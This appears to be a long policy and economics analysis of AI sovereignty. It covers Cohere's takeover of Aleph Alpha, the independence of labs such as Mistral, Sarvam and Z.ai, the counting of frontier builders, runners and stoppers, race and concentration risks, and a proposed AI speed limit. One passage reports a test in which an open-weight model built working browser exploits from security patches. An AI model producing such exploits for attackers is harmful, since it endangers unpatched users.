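The German and Canadian governments had created favorable conditions for Cohere's purchase of Aleph Alpha. They announced a digital alliance in December 2025 and signed a joint declaration on AI in February 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). Both countries' digital ministers attended when the two companies announced their plan in Berlin on April 24.

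The deal that Cohere and Aleph Alpha called a merger is a takeover paid for in shares. The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* reported that Cohere's shareholders would get about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%. Cohere's finance chief, Francois Chadwick, told Mukherjee and Ersen that "we are bringing Aleph Alpha into Cohere".

At the reported value of $20 billion for the combined company, Aleph Alpha's owners would get shares worth about $2 billion. That is about 42 times Aleph Alpha's 2025 revenue, a high price for a loss-making business. But Cohere paid with its own shares, which were valued even more highly relative to sales. The other $18 billion is 75 times the recurring revenue Cohere reported for 2025.

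heise online's *AI Collaboration* thought the deal would probably not have happened without Schwarz Group, the retailer that owns part of Aleph Alpha. Schwarz promised €500 million, which Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026) describes as "structured financing". That term can cover loans and shares with special rights, so the money may give Schwarz more influence, or less, than €500 million of ordinary shares would.

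Schwarz also owns a cloud company, Stackit. It will supply computing power to the combined company, CFi.CN reported, and Schwarz is building a German data center with room for 100,000 AI chips. Stackit will also sell the joint product as a hosted service, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). If Cohere and Schwarz fell out, Cohere could lose a funder, a data center and a sales channel at once.

Cohere can use other data center providers. Digital Journal reported that it ran no data centers of its own this spring and planned to use those of local companies, including Deutsche Telekom and Mistral. Using several providers is safer than relying on one, but Mistral is an odd choice for a company that sells control, because it offers competing models.

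The companies signed a binding agreement on September 16. Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, Ilhan Scheer, will become Cohere's chief operating officer, and its co-founder Samuel Weinbach will run research (Soltys). Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office will remain as a research center, and the combined company will have more than 1,000 employees. The German side will therefore have a good share of the senior jobs, with 10% of the equity.

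It is less clear what Germany can enforce. In April, heise online reported that the Canadians would be in charge of the new company and that no fixed rules backed its assurances about sovereignty. By September, Cohere (2026) was promising "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". The safeguards became more concrete on November 26, when Germany's digital ministry confirmed that the federal government would buy a stake in Cohere for one euro. Knauth (2026), in *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation*, reported that the stake comes with extensive special rights and that the government is considering a larger investment.

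A tiny stake like this that carries special powers is usually called a golden share. The ministry said Cohere had committed to protecting jobs, research and investment in Germany and to helping the country compete in AI. A veto over a sale of the whole company would protect Germany's independence far better, but the ministry didn't mention one. EU judges have struck down several golden shares, and in 2007 they rejected parts of the law that protected Volkswagen from takeover, so the German government may not be able to secure all the powers it wants.

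Cohere expected to complete the purchase before the end of the year, once regulators approved it. Knauth's report describes the merger as agreed but not completed, so the companies were probably still waiting at the start of December. Germany reviews foreign takeovers in addition to checking effects on competition, and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) ranks Germany's foreign-investment controls among the most established and active in Europe.

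The German government also plans to become an anchor customer and to prioritize sovereign AI when public bodies buy software, according to The Decoder. The government would then be Cohere's customer, its shareholder and one of its regulators.

Even so, the combined company might not count as European. Stan (2026), in *PwC and Cohere form an enterprise AI alliance, launching first in Canada*, points out that Europe's cloud act (unrelated to the American CLOUD Act) defines sovereignty by EU ownership and control, a definition that nobody has tested yet. Cohere's shareholders own about 90% of the merged company, and probably few of them are European. Mistral could face similar questions because its shareholders include Samsung and several American funds.

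### The test applied to five labs

The table uses the five tests above. Some entries are guesses, because private companies publish little about their votes or their largest customers.

| Lab | Ownership | Compute | Models | Customers | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Probably kept | Kept, with its own data centers | Kept | At risk from the Microsoft deal | Kept |
| Cohere | Probably kept | At risk, rented from others | Kept | Kept, with about 300 customers | Shared by Canada and Germany |
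| Sarvam | Unclear | At risk, state-provided | Kept, except in translation | At risk, with large state-linked clients | Kept |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Lost to Abu Dhabi | At risk, state-funded | Kept | Lost, with one main funder | At risk from Washington |
| Z.ai | Probably kept | Kept, with Chinese chips | Mostly kept | Kept, but increasingly concentrated | Kept |

All five labs can train their own models, so they do best in the models column. That result slightly overstates Z.ai's independence, because a lab that trains its own model can still learn a great deal from a competitor's. If American labs blocked every suspicious account, Z.ai would probably keep releasing models but take longer on each one. Sarvam's translation model is an exception because it is built on Google's Gemma, but Sarvam could switch to another open model fairly easily.

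Z.ai's result on compute is the most surprising. The US government put the company, then called Zhipu, on its trade blacklist in January 2025, so Z.ai has already lost the supplier that Mistral and Cohere fear losing. Most of Z.ai's shares have also stayed with earlier owners, since its listing in January and share sale in July together covered only about 12% of the company.

The Technology Innovation Institute belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi and doesn't need customers to survive. But the US government can attach conditions to the advanced chips it lets the Emirates buy, so the institute may have to choose its suppliers to suit Washington. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has already adapted to such pressure. It sold its stakes in Chinese companies before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024, a deal that the US and Emirati governments backed with security assurances.

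### How it ends when the money runs short

A lab that can't raise another funding round on its own has five usual options. Not all of them have a clear example among labs outside the United States.

| Ending | Case | Date | What the owners get | What stays in the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger of peers | Aleph Alpha (Germany) with Cohere | Signed September 2026 | Shares in a larger lab | A joint headquarters and promised jobs |
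| Sale to a larger firm | Silo AI (Finland) to the American chipmaker AMD | Announced July 2024 | $665m in cash | Staff and offices, under a foreign owner |
| Hiring-away of the team | Inflection (United States) to Microsoft | March 2024 | Part of a licence fee | Possibly only the company |
| Stock-market listing | Z.ai (China) | January 2026 | Shares they can sell | The whole company |
| State rescue | No clear case for a lab | — | Depends on the terms | The whole company |

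Silo AI called itself Europe's largest private AI lab and had built open models for Finnish and other Nordic languages. AMD bought it for engineers who could help customers use AMD's chips. That is a good use of them, but it isn't what a government pays for when it supports models in its own language. Smaller specialists are being bought too. Cohere agreed in May to buy Reliant AI, which works for drug companies. Baker McKenzie (2026), the law firm that advised Cohere, listed the customer relationships Cohere would acquire, including one with GSK.

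In a merger of peers, the weaker lab can bargain for jobs and offices because the stronger one wants its customers. Aleph Alpha still had government contracts and a rich shareholder when it agreed to join Cohere. A lab that waits until it has neither will get much worse terms.

Governments have the least protection when another company hires away a lab's team. Microsoft hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff without buying the company, and paid it about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Germany might use its special rights to slow a sale of Cohere, but it can't stop researchers from resigning. The closest case outside the United States is probably Stability AI in London. Several of the researchers behind its image generator left around March 2024, and some of them founded Black Forest Labs in Germany a few months later. Europe kept these founders because they started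 a new company there instead of joining a tech giant.

A stock market listing preserves more of a lab's independence than a sale, but only a fast-growing lab can count on a listing. When Z.ai sold more shares in July, their price was almost 14 times its January level. If the price had fallen, Z.ai would have had to sell a much larger stake to pay for the same research. A listed lab also has to publish its accounts, which makes its independence easier to check.

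Canada's funding of Cohere is the closest example of a state rescuing an AI lab, but Cohere was growing quickly and also had private investors. France's purchase of the supercomputer business of Atos, a heavily indebted technology company, is a clearer example of a rescue. The government agreed in 2025 to pay up to €410 million for the business because French defense depends on its machines. Rescuing a lab whose model is a year behind would be harder to justify, since a government could download a better one.

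### What each strategy puts at risk

A lab that competes at the frontier doesn't have to rely on other developers' models, but it becomes extremely dependent on its funders. The joint lab in Leicht's essay would have a dozen governments as owners rather than private investors.

A fast follower needs less money but has to learn from the labs it follows. This dependence is tolerable while several leaders compete and other followers publish their weights, because no single developer can then stop the follower from learning. Open weights help the follower's customers more than the follower itself, because customers can keep using a model even if its maker goes bankrupt.

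Selling control to companies requires less compute from a lab, since many clients buy the hardware themselves. The customer test is hardest to pass when the clients are governments. A lab can avoid relying on one ministry by selling in several countries, but each government may then ask for local offices, local data centers and special rights. Cohere has already promised jobs and investment in two countries, so it has to divide its researchers between them.

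Regional-language labs usually depend on a government for compute, on a foreign developer for a base model, or both. A successful single-task lab is in the best position commercially, because it can fund its research from sales without having to accept an investor's terms. But ElevenLabs, the best example, is incorporated in the United States, so the US government could give it an order as easily as it gave one to Anthropic.

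### Labs that live on public money

A lab that depends on its government may be independent enough for some people and not for others. A German ministry worried about an American cut-off needs a supplier Washington can't switch off, and it may not mind if Berlin has influence over it. A state-owned lab is independent enough for that purpose. A French ministry might be less happy if the German government held special rights over the lab. A newspaper or an opposition party would have good reason to worry about any lab whose survival depends on ministers, because such a lab would find it hard to refuse if officials asked it to make its model avoid a subject or help with surveillance.

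A reasonable test of independence is whether the lab would still be doing research two years after public support ended. Cohere probably would, because Canada's money makes up less than a quarter of its latest round and buys less than 5% of the company, although losing that money might frighten other investors. The Technology Innovation Institute probably wouldn't, unless it found customers quickly.

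Sarvam is in between. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, renting its 2,000 or so Blackwell chips would cost

2,000 × 8,760 hours × $4 = about $70 million a year

The $345 million Sarvam raised this year would cover this rent for almost five years if Sarvam spent it on nothing else. But the rent is about 14 times Sarvam's revenue for the year to March. Without the government's computers, Sarvam would depend on investors instead, and they could ask for a sale of the company.

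## How many actors would control frontier AI

Whether labs such as Mistral and Cohere stay independent also affects how many separate actors have a say over the most capable AI. It helps to count three kinds of actor:

- Builders are labs that can develop a frontier model.
- Runners are organizations that can use one without anyone's permission, because they have its weights and enough chips. A bank that reaches a model through an API isn't a runner, since the developer can cut it off.
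- Stoppers are governments that can make a developer withdraw a model everywhere or prevent it from training the next one.

All three numbers depend on how far behind the frontier a model can be and still count. These are rough counts for early December 2026:

| Furthest behind the frontier | Builders | Runners | Stoppers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level with it | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 months | 3 (4 for most of November) | 3 (thousands for most of November) | 1 (2 for most of November) |
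| 6 months | 5 to 10 | Thousands | 2 |
| 12 months | 10 to 13 | Thousands or more | 2 or 3 |

### Labs that can build a frontier model

The three labs at the frontier are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Counting only the top scorer would give one lab, but which lab would change from week to week. On October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57, while Google's best model had 50. In early November, Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 60, as Souissi (2026) reported in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 on another index, the ECI, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in the November 11 issue of *The Epoch Brief*.

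The choice of test matters too. On Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, Google's models held the top three places in late November, with Meta fourth and Anthropic seventh (IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026)). Moonshot's Kimi K3, the highest-ranked Chinese model, came 22nd, but it scored only 39 points below Google's top model. Under the usual formula for such ratings, that gap means people would prefer Google's model to K3 about 56% of the time.

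Labs' scores differ more on harder tests. In October, Artificial Analysis changed its index so that 60% of it uses private questions or answers. With that change, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. The mix of tasks also changed, so privacy may not explain all of the increase.

On December 3, Moonshot was 93 days behind by Raschka's measure, two days outside a three-month limit. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, so it will fall outside a six-month limit within a week unless Amazon improves it. Meta, SpaceXAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba may also be within six months, depending on the test, and are probably within twelve. MiniMax, Tencent and Mistral are the least certain to be within twelve months.

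These lags are measured from public releases, so they may understate the leaders' advantage. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. That is a longer lead than Raschka's figures suggest. Amodei knows what Anthropic has not released, but he also wants tighter export controls on China, and the case for them is stronger if there is a lead to protect.

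A limit based on compute gives a different answer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) uses the threshold in a California law, 10^26 training operations. Schwab and colleagues concluded from outside estimates that no developer based in the twenty jurisdictions, which include the EU, had reached it by July 30. Mistral and Cohere both fell short. But Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is also below the threshold, so a fixed compute threshold can exclude a model that was at the frontier when it came out.

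In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) suggest counting a country's models by generation, as air forces do with fighter jets. They would count the models in the newest generation, in the last three, and in all generations. Europe would do much better on the count of all generations than on the count of the newest, but a high total can mislead, since a few new jets can outmatch a large fleet of old ones.

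### Who can run one, and who can stop one

Only the three builders can run a frontier model without permission. Amazon and Microsoft offer Claude through their clouds, but Fable 5 became unavailable there too when Anthropic disabled it in June.

The number of actors jumps once an open-weight model counts as frontier AI. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 1.56 terabytes, Souissi reported. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 20 chips could barely hold the weights, and three standard servers with eight chips each would leave some room for users' text. At $50,000 per chip, including the servers, the three would cost $1.2 million. The 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for the earlier Kimi K3 would cost $3.2 million. Thousands of companies, universities and ministries could afford either setup. Moving the limit from 91 days to 93 therefore raises the number of actors able to run a frontier model from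 three to thousands, though only one more actor counts as having built one.

Many organizations that could run such a model will instead pay a host to run it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reported that Fireworks, an American hosting company, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, about twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. A host can cut off its customers, but they can run the same model on another host.

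Only the US government can stop all three frontier labs, as it showed with the June order. China could presumably stop Moonshot, and France could give orders to Mistral. But a government can stop only future versions of an open-weight model, since it can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

Other governments have weaker powers. The EU could keep a model out of its own market. Schwab and colleagues found that none of the jurisdictions they studied outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, and that nearly all the evaluation bodies they identified lack the power to act on their results. A government can also shut down data centers on its own soil, but Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves about 18% for all other countries.

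The countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines have more influence over future models than over current ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control have 6 to 59 manufacturers each. The Netherlands could therefore slow every lab's growth by restricting ASML's machines, although it has no frontier lab. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, argues that the structure of the chain determines where market power can lie, so the number of labs alone is a poor measure of it.

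### How many frontier labs the market can support

A simple condition limits the number of builders. Suppose N equal labs share yearly revenue of R, so each takes in R ÷ N. If each has a gross margin of m and must spend F a year on research to stay level with the others, it can cover that cost only if m × R ÷ N is at least F. Therefore,

N ≤ m × R ÷ F

These numbers are illustrative. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $108 billion. Google's revenue from its models is hard to separate from the rest of its business. If that revenue is about $40 billion a year, R is roughly $150 billion.

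F is about $24 billion a year based on the earlier estimate of Anthropic's research compute, or $30 billion based on the same 60% research share of OpenAI's planned compute for 2026. Anthropic's gross margin was about 40% in 2025, and would have been around 75% in the third quarter of 2026 if 60% of its compute bill was for research. The table shows the largest number of labs the market could support.

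| Gross margin | F = $24bn | F = $30bn |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 75% | 4.7 | 3.8 |

The estimated limit of two to four labs is close to the actual number, though partly because the estimate uses inputs from those same labs. Counting salaries and marketing would lower the limit. Investors and rich parent companies can raise it for years by covering losses, as they do at OpenAI and Meta.

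A new lab with research costs of $24 billion and a 60% margin would need revenue of $40 billion a year, about 100 times Mistral's annualized revenue in February.

Even if the market keeps growing, it may never have room for Mistral. The economist John Sutton showed why in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), which compared 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Salt producers can't do much to make their salt more attractive than a rival's, so a larger market can support more of them. Breakfast cereal makers can advertise, and a successful campaign earns more in a larger market, so the leading firms spend more as the market grows and their rivals have to match them. Each firm's fixed cost (F) then rises with the market's total revenue (R). If F is always a fifth of R and the gross margin is 60%, the market supports three firms whether customers spend $10 billion or $1 trillion.

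AI labs compete through research much as cereal makers compete through advertising. A lab with more revenue can pay for a better model, and the others have to keep up or lose customers. But Anthropic's research compute grew only about sixfold between 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, at an annual rate, while its revenue grew about 15-fold. Research growing more slowly than revenue would leave room for more labs. That room may be shrinking, since Anthropic's compute spending rose by more than 70% in the latest quarter and its revenue by 47%. The number of labs also depends on how many customers insist on the best model. If some prefer a model that is better at speech or runs on their own servers, a lab can stay in business without matching the leader's research budget.

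*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) concluded that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than several. Training costs a lot and serving one more customer costs little, so the average cost falls as a lab grows. A lab can also use the same staff and data for several models, and newcomers struggle to get talent and computing power. Vipra and Korinek allowed that a few firms might lead the market instead of one, and they expected intense competition among models behind the frontier.

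Three years later, the three companies they named as the main developers are still at the frontier, and Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in revenue. Serving customers turned out to be expensive, which may be one reason no monopoly has appeared. Inference cost Anthropic about 60 cents for every dollar of revenue in 2025. The less a lab saves by being large, the weaker the tendency toward monopoly. Price cuts and discounts also show that three firms can compete hard.

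The prediction about the rest of the market has held up well, as MiniMax found when it tried to raise its prices. The condition for N also applies to this part of the market, with smaller numbers. If customers spent $10 billion a year on models behind the frontier and labs earned a 25% margin, the market could support almost four labs with research budgets like Z.ai's. At least six Chinese companies are already competing in that market.

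### How each strategy changes the numbers

| Strategy | Builders | Runners | Stoppers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint frontier lab | One more | The lab, and any members that hold the weights | At least one more |
| Closed fast follower | None at the frontier, one more behind it | One more | Its home government, for its own models |
| Open-weight follower | None at the frontier, one more behind it | Thousands more | Its home government, but only for new releases |
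| Selling control | None | One for each client that holds the weights | Little change |
| Regional languages | Usually none | More in that language | Little change |
| A single task | None for general models | More for that task | Little change |

A lab adds a builder at the frontier only if it reaches the frontier. The coalition lab that Leicht described would add one, but it would also take in about half the existing labs in its member countries, so there might be fewer builders a year behind the frontier. It would add a dozen stoppers if any of a dozen members could veto a model, but only one, the coalition itself, if members decided by majority vote.

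Open weights let more organizations run strong models but don't give them the ability to make one. If Moonshot stopped publishing its weights, every organization now running Kimi K3.1 Pro could keep using it, but would need another developer to produce a successor. A second open-weight lab of similar quality would hardly increase the number of organizations able to run strong models, because those that could run its models can already run Kimi. But they would no longer depend on one developer for new models.

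Selling control works the same way on a smaller scale. If all of Cohere's 300 or so customers held its weights and could keep them, about 300 more actors could run Cohere's model, but Cohere would still be the only one able to improve it. Whether those customers would be running a near-frontier model depends on how good Cohere's models are.

Mergers also change the number of actors. Cohere's purchase of Aleph Alpha barely reduces the capacity to build frontier models, because Aleph Alpha had already stopped competing with the leading ones. But the purchase gives the German government rights over a company that previously answered mainly to Canada.

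### The danger of racing

People who worry about AI accidents often want fewer builders, because labs that fear losing a race may skip precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this mathematically. In the model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and only the winner's AI matters. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, so a less capable team can compensate by taking more risk. The winner's s is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

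Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. Giving up a little safety hurts a team only if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n. In return, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ for each unit of safety it gives up, and winning instead of losing is worth e × s to it. Teams stop cutting safety when the cost and the benefit are equal, that is, when 1/n = e × s ÷ μ. This gives

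s = μ ÷ (n × e), up to a maximum of 1

With μ set to 1, the chances of disaster are:

| Teams | Enmity of 0.5 | Enmity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 50% | 75% |

In the model, more teams and more enmity between them both increase the danger, especially if risk-taking matters more than skill (a low μ). This is plausible, though the exact percentages mean little. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, surprisingly, that the danger increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities.

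The model's biggest weakness is its assumption that the winner takes everything. Three labs have shared the frontier for years, and a lab that comes second loses some sales but gets another chance with its next release. The assumption would become more realistic if AI sped up AI research so much that a small lead grew quickly. Some people in the race do feel the pressure. In September, Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom".

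A lab well behind the frontier probably adds little to this pressure. A team in the model can gain at most one unit by giving up all its safety, so the leader can ignore any team that everyone knows is more than one unit behind. If Mistral is a year behind OpenAI, it gives OpenAI little reason to hurry. A joint lab that reached the frontier would be a more serious rival, and its governments might expect it to win.

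More builders also make agreements harder to reach. Today, two governments could set rules for almost every lab within six months of the frontier. A joint lab would add at least one party to the negotiations, and perhaps a dozen. The new parties might be more willing to accept limits than Washington or Beijing, but each could also hold out for better terms.

Open weights pose a different safety problem because anyone can get the model, including careless and malicious people. Bogaart and colleagues reported an Epoch AI test in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 worked backward from security patches to the flaws they fix. It then built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Defenders can use the same model, but they have to get a fix to more than 200 million users, while an attacker needs to find only some who haven't installed it yet.

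### The danger of concentrated power

Belfield proposed that the United States and its allies eventually carry out the largest training runs in one public-private project. It would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot worked, and later absorb the remaining projects. Belfield argued that this could be safer, more secure and more legitimate than leaving frontier AI to large technology companies or to one country. Western labs would no longer race one another, and spies would have fewer sites to target. Allies in the project could also object if the United States tried to misuse it.

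The race model gives this idea only limited support. If three American labs and Moonshot are in the race, merging the American labs cuts the number of teams from four to two. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 1, this lowers the chance of disaster from 50% to zero. But if China sees the merged project as a threat and enmity doubles, the chance returns to 50%. The benefit of merging depends largely on whether a single project would make a deal with China easier or convince China that it had to race.

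A single project would also have no outside check. If OpenAI's managers do something alarming now, customers and employees can move to Anthropic or Google, and rival researchers can show that a safer method works. With only one project, customers and employees could only complain to the people running it. A government that controlled the only frontier AI could use it against political opponents or allies, and outsiders would struggle to learn what the AI could do. The Fable 5 order was a small example of such control, as American organizations regained access to Mythos 5 before foreign partners did.

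Vipra and Korinek saw risks both in having one dominant AI company and in having several competitors. A dominant company can afford to spend more on safety because it has less reason to rush. It also bears more of the damage if its AI causes an accident. But if the whole economy uses one model, a single flaw can cause failures everywhere at once, and a dominant company can gain too much influence over its regulators. They thought open models would reduce concentration but make misuse easier.

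For a lab outside the United States, the case for joining the frontier therefore rests more on limiting concentrated power than on preventing accidents. Another frontier builder under a different government would make it harder for Washington to control everyone's access, but it would also make the race somewhat more dangerous. A lab that stays behind the frontier offers less protection from American control but adds less to the race. Someone who expects the next few generations of AI to be hard to control should give more weight to the danger of the race, while someone who mainly fears governments and large companies should want another builder.

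### How a speed limit would affect followers

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026) proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on how fast the frontier advances. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to develop the next one. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Parekh says the law would cover only companies at or near the frontier.

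Anthropic has unilaterally adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days, during which it still allows safety and security work. It has also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to at least January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quoted Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, judged 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

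The wait would slow the leaders less than its length suggests, since researchers could keep using the previous model. The Straits Times reported a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Suppose the newest model makes research 2 times as fast as work without AI, and the previous one makes it 1.7 times as fast. Each day of waiting then costs 15% of a day's progress. If a leader trains two such models a year, its yearly loss is:

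| Wait per model | Progress lost per year |
|---|---|
| 14 days | About 4 days |
| 60 days | 18 days |
| 90 days | 27 days |

A follower that kept its own pace would catch up by those 27 days a year. That would help Moonshot, which is 93 days behind, but wouldn't close the gap quickly. The effect would be much greater if each new model were far more helpful than the last. In the extreme case where the leaders made no progress while waiting, two 60-day waits would delay them by 120 days and close Moonshot's gap within a year. But a follower that learns mainly from the leaders would slow down with them, so it could come close more easily than it could overtake them.

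Under the proposal, if a leader sold its new model during the wait, an exempt follower could use it for research that the leader itself had to postpone. The follower could also train on the model's outputs. The leader could try to forbid both uses, as Anthropic already limits how its most advanced models can be used to develop rivals, or it could withhold the model. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. If long delays before release became normal, followers would have less to learn from, and Mistral might be worse off than with no speed limit.

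An American law wouldn't directly bind Moonshot or Mistral, but the United States could extend its reach by controlling access to chips. Belfield proposed an agreement under which countries could import advanced chips only if they had certified rules for frontier AI. A European lab that caught up would then face the same wait as OpenAI. Amodei also wants tighter export controls on China, so Chinese labs would be chasing slower leaders with fewer chips, and the loss of chips could easily hurt them more than the slower leaders would help.

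Compliance would cost small labs more relative to their budgets. If testing and evaluators cost $100 million a year, that would equal about 0.4% of Anthropic's spending on research compute, nearly 16% of Z.ai's research budget, and about a quarter of Mistral's annualized February revenue. Exempting labs well behind the frontier would avoid this burden but give them a reason to stop just short of the exemption's cutoff.

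A slower pace might let more labs survive at the frontier. If the leaders could cut their research spending by a fifth, from $24 billion to about $19 billion, then at a 60% margin the market in the earlier example could support 4.7 labs instead of 3.8. But the leaders might spend the savings on competing in other ways. Because official testers could block both training and releases, the American government would also have a regular way to stop frontier models, whereas in June it had to improvise with export controls.

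Karpf (2026) argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* against Amodei's September plan, saying that a company winning the race shouldn't set its pace. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* doubted that a slowdown would happen, given the labs' competing incentives. Labs catching up to the leaders add to those incentives. The closer Moonshot gets, the more a 90-day wait hurts the leaders, and the harder it will be to persuade Congress to impose one.
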